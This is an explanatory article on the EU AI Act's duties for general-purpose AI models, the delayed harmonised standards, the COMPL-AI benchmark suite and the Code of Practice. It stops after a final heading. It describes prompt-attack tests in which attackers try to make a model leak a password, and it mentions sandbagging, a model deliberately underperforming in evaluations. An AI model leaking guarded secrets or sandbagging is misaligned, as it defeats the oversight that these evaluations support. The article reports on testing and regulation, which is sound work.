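# Philipp Guldimann's COMPL-AI and the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

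## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose AI, and the standards meant to make it precise

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Some of its duties fall on the providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. Large language models are the main example. The Act sets out these duties in broad terms and does not specify how to measure whether a model meets them.

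Several groups have tried to close that gap. In October 2024 Philipp Guldimann and eleven co-authors from ETH Zurich, the company LatticeFlow AI and the research institute INSAIT published COMPL-AI. It turns the Act's text into technical requirements and then into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI models, was then coordinating work on a voluntary Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. A slower effort to write formal technical standards had been under way since 2023.

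### Systems, models and the compute threshold

The AI Act's basic distinction is between AI systems, which it regulates by the risk they pose, and GPAI models, which it regulates by capability, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). An AI system is high-risk if people use it in a sensitive area listed in the Act or as a safety component of a regulated product. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples.

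One model can trigger both sets of rules. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-sorting tool on a language model licensed from a large developer, the developer must meet the duties for GPAI models. The recruitment firm provides a high-risk system, so it must meet a separate, longer list of requirements covering risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

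Article 51 defines a smaller group, GPAI models with systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, the model learns from. By that rule, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations for a model with 400 billion parameters, which is above the threshold, and about 6.3 × 10^24 for a model with 70 billion, which is below it.

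A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include its benchmark results and number of users.

### The duties, and one that nobody can test as written

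Article 53 applies to every provider of a GPAI model, with four duties:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and with what results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give downstream firms enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs by rights holders from text and data mining;
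- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

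Some of these requirements are fairly easy to check. For example, an official can compare a developer's training-data summary with the template the AI Office has published. It is harder to check whether a developer has evaluated its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A developer that wants to know whether its newest model could help a novice make a pathogen more dangerous could give the model a multiple-choice virology exam, or run a trial in which some novices work with the model and others with only a search engine. The two methods may well produce different results for the same model, and so may the same exam with different instructions. Someone also has to decide how bad a result must be before it matters.

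Article 55 settles none of this, and no harmonised standard yet supplies the evaluation protocol. From the text alone, a regulator can establish that a provider evaluated something, but not that it evaluated the right thing well enough. Article 51 leaves the same gap at the earlier step of judging whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which it bases on "indicators and benchmarks" without naming any. Gaps like these led the COMPL-AI team to call for concrete standards.

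### Standards, codes and guidelines

Three instruments can supply the missing detail, and their legal force differs a good deal.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), a high-risk system or GPAI model that conforms to such a standard is presumed to conform to the Act, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. This presumption applies only after the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission explains in its questions and answers on standardisation that the presumption in practice moves the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the provider is in breach.

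A code of practice carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", and a provider who uses neither must show some other adequate means of compliance. Parliament and Council made the difference explicit when they amended the Act in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Recital 41 describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and no presumption of conformity. For that reason, the amendment also removed the Commission's power under Article 56 to approve a code by a formal implementing act, leaving only an assessment that the code is adequate. A provider who follows such a code has an accepted way to argue that it complies, but still has to demonstrate compliance.

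Commission guidelines have even less legal force. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act and intends to apply it, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models deal mostly with which models are covered and who counts as their provider, so they do little to clarify how models should be evaluated.

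If standards don't arrive or fall short, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, and these carry a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use that power.

### What JTC 21 is writing, and why it is late

The standards for the Act come from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act, they set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21. The Commission sent its first formal request for standards, M/593, in May 2023. It covers ten areas: risk management, data governance, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

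All ten concern high-risk systems, apparently largely because of timing. The May 2023 request followed the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on GPAI models. Parliament and Council added one during the negotiations. The Commission replaced the request in June 2025 with an amended version, M/613, which still covered only high-risk systems even though the Act was already law. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, notes the exclusion and adds that the standards should still work for high-risk systems that contain a GPAI model. The recruitment firm with the CV-sorter can therefore expect some help from JTC 21, but the developer of the underlying model can expect very little.

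CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then the extended one, August 2025. According to the Joint Research Centre, experts had trouble agreeing on what the new standards should cover. They also could not just adopt existing international work, because it mostly protects the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the people AI affects. The Commission tested one candidate, the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, against the Act's rules on quality management and rejected it because its idea of risk differs from the Act's. This account comes from the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, which also describes a review of all the drafts a year earlier. In that review, about a dozen officials found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

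In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the plan. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft succeeded, the boards would skip the formal vote and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. The target was the last quarter of 2026. As a result, people outside the small group see a draft late, and objections raised during a successful enquiry cannot change the first version that takes effect.

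By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had finished one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems. They adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission's decision to reference it in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still in development.

EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. The standard covers how a company organises its work, including governance, life-cycle control and record keeping. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that "This standard changes everything", but a provider could follow the standard closely and still not know what error rate is acceptable in a system that sorts CVs.

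Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, had observed in remarks reported by Euronews (2025) that standards bodies tend to specify a process more than a result. He said this "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder", since a system could carry the CE mark, the EU's sign of product conformity, and still discriminate. Later standards may go further, because the Commission's checklist for reviewing them includes reproducible tests that can objectively verify compliance. But the Joint Research Centre expected even the accuracy standard to set rules for choosing metrics and thresholds and justifying the choice, rather than fix them for every high-risk system.

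### The dispute over who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, thinks the standards settle much more than technical details, so it cares who sits on JTC 21. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, she accepted part of the group's premise, writing that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems in ways that protect safety and fundamental rights.

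The complaint relies on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the public should also see the minutes of JTC 21, its members' affiliations and the names of the clients that consultants on the committee represent.

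The Commission answers that a standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so drafts and minutes are not law and the 2024 judgment does not apply to them. It adds that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also says it does not have the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

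The two sides also disagree about who dominates the standards work. Corporate Europe Observatory counted corporate interests as 56% of the experts working on AI in the French national standards body, 50% in the British and 58% in the Dutch. The Commission pointed to a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Both can be right, since the first set of figures covers three national bodies and the second covers the European committee. The survey is also weak evidence because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients. The complainant wants information about whom consultants work for to be published, among other things.

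Anjinho was not satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the work, but noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. It is therefore still legally unsettled whether the public has a right to them. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency, as the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates.

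### New dates for high-risk systems, no standards for models

The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. It entered into force six days before they would have begun to apply. In its recitals, Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to the delayed standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

| Rules | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
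|--|--|--|
| Duties for GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties, including fines | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems in the listed areas (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The first two rows are odd. Providers of high-risk systems got up to sixteen more months because their standards were late, but the duties of GPAI providers took effect on schedule even though no standards exist for GPAI models. Providers of GPAI models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

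No such standards are on the way either. Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay" for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", for GPAI models. European Parliament Research reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had requested none for models and had instead pointed providers to the Code of Practice as a comparable practical tool. The Commission has chosen to test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

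There is a decent case for waiting, because a protocol for testing the most capable models could be out of date before a committee had agreed on it, and a code is easier to revise. But waiting disadvantages providers who want legal certainty and anyone who wants "standardised protocols" to refer to something definite. In October 2026 the Commission proposed speeding up European standard-setting in general, as reported in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). However, the one AI standard with legal effect took almost three and a half years from request to Official Journal. At that pace, a request sent today for GPAI models would produce its first result in the spring of 2030.

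## How COMPL-AI turns the Act into tests, and what the tests found

In June 2023, while the Act was still a draft, Stanford researchers graded ten AI developers against it in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They took 22 requirements from the European Parliament's version and scored each developer from 0 to 4 on the 12 that could be judged from public information. BigScience came first with 36 out of 48 points for its BLOOM model, as Techzine's *Research* reported, while AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each got less than a quarter of the points. Developers lost the most points on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing, largely because they published so little about them.

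The Stanford team read documents without running any models. Sixteen months later, in *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) evaluated twelve language models with tests they had derived from the final text of the Act.

Philipp Guldimann and Alexander Spiridonov are the paper's equal-contribution first authors, listed alphabetically. The paper gives Guldimann's affiliation as ETH Zurich, and LatticeFlow AI's team page has listed him as a junior machine learning engineer. His known public position on the Act is the one in the paper. The team members quoted in Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?* and in the launch release from INSAIT (2024) are three of his co-authors: Martin Vechev, the ETH professor who founded INSAIT and co-founded LatticeFlow AI; Petar Tsankov, the company's chief executive; and Robin Staab, a doctoral student in Vechev's group. LatticeFlow AI's business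 is assessing AI systems, so it stands to gain if regulators and customers adopt tests like these, but the code and the legal mapping are public, and anyone can check the choices behind them.

### From legal duties to properties of a model

The team first collected requirements from the whole Act, combining those for GPAI models, GPAI models with systemic risk and high-risk systems. One language model can fall under several of these sets of rules, as the model inside the recruitment firm's CV-sorter does. The team left users to work out which category applies to them.

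They then restated each requirement as a property of the model alone, because they had no access to the other parts of a deployed system, such as filters, an interface and perhaps a human reviewer. This step narrows some duties considerably. Article 13, for example, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. COMPL-AI instead tests calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. (If it is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct.) Calibration is useful to measure, but a well-calibrated model may still not show how it reached its answers, and the team concedes that calibration covers only part of the requirement.

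Next, the team sorted these technical requirements under six of the seven ethical principles in Recital 27 of the Act, such as transparency, and privacy and data governance. They left out the seventh, accountability, because the Act does not define it. They also found that the principle of human agency and oversight imposes no technical requirement on a model on its own, so only five principles produce scores. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), who built a dashboard on COMPL-AI for the bank BNP Paribas, point out in *VERA* that the recital's principles are not binding.

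Each requirement carries tags for the legal categories it applies to: GP for all general-purpose models, GP-SR for only those with systemic risk, and HR for high-risk systems. The last step was to attach existing benchmarks, and 12 of the 18 requirements have at least one. Four others call for a form or a summary, such as a summary of the energy used in training. The remaining two, explainability and corrigibility, have no usable test. Language models can explain their answers, but the explanations are often unreliable, and Guldimann and his colleagues knew of no rigorous way to measure how well an output is explained.

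The legal basis for the corrigibility requirement looks weak, apart from the question of how to measure it. The team took the requirement from Article 7, which sets out factors for deciding whether to add a type of system to the high-risk list. One factor is how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. That factor is used to classify systems and doesn't directly oblige a provider to build a corrigible model.

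### Following two duties to their tests

The paper cites the Article 55 duty of adversarial testing under "robustness and predictability", where the tests mostly alter harmless questions rather than attack the model. One of them takes 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, adds typos, dialect or filler words, and measures how much of its accuracy the model keeps.

The attacks are under "cyberattack resilience", which the team derived from Article 15 on high-risk systems and from a different part of Article 55, the duty to protect a model with adequate cybersecurity. The link to the Act is therefore less direct than it looks, but a provider using the suite would run both sets of tests anyway, since both requirements have the same tags (GP-SR and HR).

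The main attack test is Tensor Trust, a collection of 126,000 attacks that players wrote for an online game. The model receives a secret password and an instruction to reply "access granted" only to someone who enters it. An attack succeeds if the model leaks the password or grants access without it, and the score is the share of attacks that fail. Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.57. It also passed 64% of the cases in LLM RuLES, which has 14 scenarios where the model must follow a rule whatever the user writes. Its cyberattack resilience score is the average of the two results, 0.60.

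This tests something deployers care about, but it's a weak stand-in for the duty in Article 55. The attacks are a fixed list, whereas a human expert who fails with one prompt will change tactics. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) treats such static tests as a complement to expert-led attacks and concludes that public benchmarks alone are not enough evidence of a comprehensive risk assessment. Guarding a password also has little to do with most of the large-scale harms Article 55 addresses.

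COMPL-AI changes the Article 53 duty to adopt a copyright policy even more when it turns that duty into a benchmark. The team reasoned that it is most important for a generative model not to output protected text, and that the risk is highest when the model has memorised that text. They therefore wrote the requirement as "no copyright infringement", tagged it GP, and used a memorisation test as the benchmark.

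The test uses 1,000 samples from copyrighted books in the Pile, a public dataset used to train many open models. The model receives the beginning of a passage and continues it. The passage counts as memorised if fewer than five single-character edits would turn the continuation into the original, or if the two score above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences they share. All twelve models scored between 0.98 and 1.00.

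The resulting test no longer measures a company's copyright policy. A company with no policy could score 0.99 as long as its model didn't recite these particular books, and a company that had licensed all of them could fail if its model did. The test also can't detect whether a developer ignored an opt-out, the one thing the article specifically mentions. COMPL-AI makes a narrower criticism, that the test covers only a certain set of books and that memorisation is notoriously hard to quantify.

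### How the scores add up

Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. COMPL-AI takes the unweighted average of the benchmarks within each requirement, then of the requirements within each principle, and finally of the five principles. For example, Llama 3-70B's transparency score is the average of four requirement scores: 0.73 for capabilities, 0.87 for interpretability, 1.00 for disclosing that it is an AI, and 0 for traceability.

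(0.73 + 0.87 + 1.00 + 0) / 4 = 0.65

The model got the zero because it lacks a watermark, a statistical pattern in generated text that lets a detector recognise it later. With that requirement left out of the scoring, its transparency score would be 0.87 and its overall score would rise from 0.79 to 0.83. Every model scored zero on this requirement. Open models did so automatically, because existing watermarks work through a wrapper around the model, which anyone running an open model can remove. Article 50(2) places the duty on providers of systems that generate text, and a provider could add a watermark to the system even though the model has none.

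A zero that two models share can also change their order when some results are missing. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 on transparency and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.64. Both averages include a zero for traceability, but it counts for a third of Claude's average and only a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's, because the team could not run the interpretability tests on Claude. Without traceability, Claude is marginally ahead, by 0.96 to 0.95.

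Guldimann and colleagues justify plain averages by noting that the Act never ranks its requirements. That's a sensible default for a research tool, and any other weights would have needed a defence too. But an average lets a high score on one requirement offset a low score on another, and the lack of a ranking doesn't mean the Act allows this; a provider can't, for example, make up for an unmarked output by writing better code.

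The weights are also less equal than they seem, because a grouping in one of the Act's recitals in effect sets them. Harmful content is the only scored requirement under its principle, so it determines 20% of the overall score. Traceability shares its principle with three others and determines 5%. Yet traceability comes from a binding article, while COMPL-AI derives the harmful-content requirement from recitals, which have no binding force of their own.

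Research on benchmarks in general gives more reasons to be cautious about plain averages. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) argues that there is no prior reason to weight tasks equally, as there is with voters in an election, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) warns that a few outlying tasks can dominate a plain average. The plain average is still the default, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026). Quériaux and colleagues chose unequal weights for the summary gauge in their dashboard: 0.35 for cyber resilience, 0.25 for toxicity and 0.20 each for privacy and robustness. They left out capability because a more capable model is not necessarily safer. These choices reflect a bank's priorities, and another user could reasonably choose differently.

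The overall score also ignores the category tags. The requirements for robustness, cyberattack resilience and interpretability don't apply to a provider whose model has no systemic risk and is not part of a high-risk system. Averaging the remaining requirements in the same way gives Llama 3-70B 0.80 and the much smaller Mistral-7B 0.79. Their published overall scores are 0.79 and 0.72, so nearly all of that gap comes from requirements that wouldn't apply to such a provider.

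COMPL-AI has no single overall score. Averaging the principles gives GPT-4 Turbo 0.84, while averaging the requirements directly gives it 0.81. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* noted that the reports on the project's website give it 0.89. The scores for individual requirements are much more informative. Guldimann and his colleagues wrote that they did not mean to rank models, although the project now has a public leaderboard.

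### The results in 2024

The twelve models were current or recent in 2024, and the suite has changed since, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Overall scores ran from 0.72 for Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo. The range is narrow partly because every model scored at least 0.96 on two of the five principles.

| Requirement | Tags | What the tests measure | Scores |
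|--|--|--|--|
| Robustness and predictability | GP-SR, HR | Stable answers when prompts change | 0.53–0.90 |
| Cyberattack resilience | GP-SR, HR | Resistance to prompt attacks | 0.27–0.80 |
| Training data suitability | GP, HR | Toxicity and bias in the training data | not run |
| No copyright infringement | GP | Reciting passages from books | 0.98–1.00 |
| User privacy protection | GP, HR | Revealing email addresses | 1.00 |
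| Capabilities | GP, GP-SR, HR | Knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, coding | 0.48–0.91 |
| Interpretability | HR | Calibration | 0.61–0.98 |
| Disclosure of AI presence | GP, HR | Denying being human | 0.36–1.00 |
| Traceability | GP, HR | Watermarking | 0.00 |
| Absence of bias | GP, HR | Stereotypes in answers and completions | 0.65–0.86 |
| Fairness | GP, HR | Equal treatment in two tasks | 0.37–0.63 |
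| Harmful content and toxicity | GP, HR | Toxic language in responses | 0.96–0.99 |

COMPL-AI's best-supported finding is that high capability doesn't guarantee good results on the other requirements. Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.71 on capabilities, which was good for an open model, but came last on interpretability and third from last on disclosure. Yi-34B correctly denied being human in only about 27 of 74 questions. Smaller models, especially the older ones, tended to be less robust. Comparisons with the closed models are less reliable, because the team copied some of their capability scores from the developers' own reports and could not run every test on them. Claude 3 Opus's robustness score, for example, is based on only two of the five tests.

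The near-perfect privacy scores are very weak evidence that the models protect personal data. The test gives a model someone's name and checks whether it completes the sentence with that person's email address. The team did not know what most of the models had been trained on, so they used names and email addresses from the Pile, a public training dataset. No model leaked anything. Guldimann and colleagues write that current benchmarks cannot detect memorisation in any of the models, and they make much the same criticism of the copyright test.

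Fairness has the opposite problem, since its low scores may overstate how unfair the models were. The requirement averages two tests. In one, the model predicts from census-style data whether a person earns above a certain amount, and loses points if its predictions depend on sex. The models did reasonably well, scoring 0.68 to 1.00. But the test ignores accuracy, so a model that put everybody in the lower bracket would get a perfect score.

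The other test, which lowers the models' fairness scores, asks for 20 films by a given director, first for a neutral user and then for one described by, say, religion or age. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists with ten films in common score 10/30, or 0.33. For each attribute, the test keeps the score of the worst-treated group. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.41. A model whose recommendations vary from one run to the next will lose points even if religion has no influence on them, and adjusting recommendations to someone's age isn't obviously discrimination. Mistral-7B's fairness score of 0.51 is the average of 1.00 on income and 0.02 on films, so it doesn't show that the model is moderately unfair.

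### The claim that no model complied

Sciena reported that none of the models fully met the Act's requirements. INSAIT wrote in its release that several models fell short and that many scored only around 50% on cybersecurity and fairness. The release also included a welcome from a Commission spokesperson.

Guldimann and colleagues argue instead that no popular model complied even with the Act's non-technical requirements, primarily because developers disclosed too little about training and training data. Bommasani and colleagues had found something similar in 2023. The missing watermark is the only test result that Guldimann and colleagues treat as a breach.

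Missing disclosure is decent evidence that outsiders couldn't verify compliance, but it doesn't establish non-compliance. In October 2024 the duties for GPAI models and high-risk systems did not yet apply. Even now, a provider owes its technical documentation to the authorities, not the public, so it can meet that duty while publishing very little of it. COMPL-AI acknowledges that providers might demonstrate better compliance by showing regulators proprietary information. That makes it hard to defend the paper's further claim that nobody could currently develop a high-risk system on top of these models.

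The scores can't settle the matter either, because the Act sets no pass mark for fairness, robustness or any other score. Guldimann and his coauthors say they cannot draw conclusions about compliance from their results until concrete standards exist. They add in a footnote that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software, that nobody should read its results in a legally binding context, and that they are not affiliated with any EU government body.

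They called for standards that would specify what each requirement means in technical terms, how to check it, and how to interpret the results. The last is still missing for the accuracy of high-risk systems, where *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or case law that clarifies what level is "appropriate". Users who need a pass mark have to set their own. Quériaux and colleagues divide their scores into bands at 0.40 and 0.70, and call these thresholds policy choices. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes that a provider declare a robustness threshold and justify it, using the level claimed in its technical documentation and the largest drop it will tolerate. An automated check would then confirm that the system meets the threshold and that the threshold is above a minimum for the field. That minimum would come from a published benchmark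 or, once there is one, a harmonised standard.

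## How the Code of Practice was drafted, what it asks and how it is enforced

COMPL-AI appeared in October 2024, just as work on the Code of Practice was starting. The AI Office had called for participants at the end of July and opened the process on 30 September with an online plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission.

The AI Office organised the process but left the writing to 13 independent experts, whom it appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical measures. The European Commission explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that model providers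 also had separate workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October, because the Code is mainly addressed to them.

### Four rounds of drafting

The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024. It consisted largely of principles, including simpler compliance for small firms and exemptions for open-source models. The plan was to finish four rounds of drafting by April and have a final text by 1 May 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

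The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. A main dispute was over which risks every provider of a systemic-risk model would have to assess. The December draft included large-scale illegal discrimination. The March draft moved it, along with other risks to fundamental rights, to a list that providers could choose to consider. Civil society groups and several of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected.

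The final text of the Code requires providers to consider five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and to draw on examples that include discrimination. A provider can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but it must treat the four risks that remained compulsory as systemic.

Rightsholders did less well, as the final text dropped a measure from the March draft that would have required providers obtaining datasets from others to find out whether the original crawler respected opt-outs. At the end of July 2025, a broad coalition of authors', music, film and press organisations rejected the result.

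The March draft also had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final text has ten. Much of the reduction comes from merging commitments. For example, notifying the AI Office was a separate commitment and is now part of the commitments on frameworks and model reports. Independent external evaluation moved to an appendix but is still compulsory in most cases. The final text weakens whistleblower protection more. The March draft would have committed signatories not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities, while the final text lists non-retaliation as one of seven examples of what may indicate a "healthy risk culture".

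Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, said, "Model providers obtained important concessions", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. He also credited lawmakers with securing provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Benifei had taken part in the dispute, but the changes between March and July are consistent with both claims.

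The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and just over three weeks before the duties it covers began to apply. More than 1,000 stakeholders had contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

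### Transparency and copyright

The first two chapters are for all providers of GPAI models and cover the duties in Article 53. The centre of the transparency chapter is the Model Documentation Form, a template that a provider fills in before it releases a model in the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists its fields:

- the model's name, version, release date and licence, and how the provider distributes it;
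- its architecture, size, and input and output formats;
- intended and permitted uses, and the software and hardware it depends on;
- how the provider trained it, and why it made the main design choices;
- the source, type and amount of training data, and how the provider selected it and dealt with bias;
- the computing power and energy used.

The form marks which items are for the AI Office, which for national authorities and which for downstream firms. A recruitment firm that builds a CV-sorting tool on another company's model can ask for the items marked for downstream firms and should normally get them within 14 days. The provider must keep the form up to date and store it for ten years. The Code encourages providers to publish the information but doesn't require it.

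The copyright chapter has five measures. A signatory must:

1. write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and put someone in charge of it;
2. crawl only content it can lawfully access, without bypassing paywalls, and avoid websites that EU authorities have identified as persistent infringers;
3. respect machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to leave alone;
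4. use technical safeguards against infringing output and prohibit infringing uses in its terms;
5. name a contact point for rightsholders and handle their complaints.

Only the fourth measure concerns the model's output, and it includes no test for memorised text and no maximum rate of copying. An official can check the others by reading a policy, a crawler's settings or a log of complaints. A company that follows all five may still infringe copyright, and the courts decide whether it has.

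### The safety and security cycle

The third chapter covers the duties in Article 55 and applies only to models with systemic risk. It is by far the longest, with 32 of the Code's 40 measures by the European Parliamentary Research Service's (2025) count. Yet the chairs and vice-chairs drafted it assuming that it would bind only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces with the full text.

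The developer that wants to know whether its newest model could help a novice make a pathogen more dangerous starts with a **framework**, a document that describes how the company manages systemic risk. The framework defines tiers of risk and outlines the safeguards for each tier. It also sets the points during development at which staff will run quick checks, and estimates when one of the company's models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release and within four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model meets the threshold for systemic risk. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy.

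The next step is **risk identification**. Four risks are compulsory for every model:

- *chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse;
- *loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- *cyber offence*: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
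- *harmful manipulation*: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer looks for further risks using the five broad types and writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. In one scenario, a novice might use the model to solve problems in a home laboratory.

In the **analysis**, the developer tests the model and combines the results with other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews. The Code accepts methods including question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (attacks by human testers) and human uplift studies, so both the virology exam and the trial with novices would qualify. An appendix also requires the results to be accurate within the test itself, which might mean a large enough sample and no exam questions in the training data. Others must be able to reproduce the evaluation, and its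 result must be a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. The last condition is a problem for a developer that relies on the exam alone, because it would have to explain why exam answers predict what a novice can do in a laboratory.

The testers must also try to bring out the model's full capabilities. They must match the skill of the people who might misuse it and guard against sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming in a test). They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

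The developer then makes the **acceptance decision**. It compares its findings with its tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something or users get round the safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the developer may go ahead. If not, it must hold back or restrict the model, add **mitigations** and repeat the assessment. Mitigations could include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or giving access only to vetted users.

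The minimum for security against theft is more concrete. Developers must at least plan for insiders and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access to the company. The minimum does not include hostile states. Developers are exempt from this commitment if their model is less capable than one anybody can download.

As the last step before release, the developer sends the AI Office a **Model Report**. In it, the developer justifies its decision, states what would invalidate that justification, and includes all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. The developer normally updates the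 report at least every six months for its most capable models.

After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and gives outside researchers free access for testing. It also reports serious incidents, with a deadline that depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

| Harm | First report due within |
|--|--|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
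| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

### Rules for the evidence, but no pass mark

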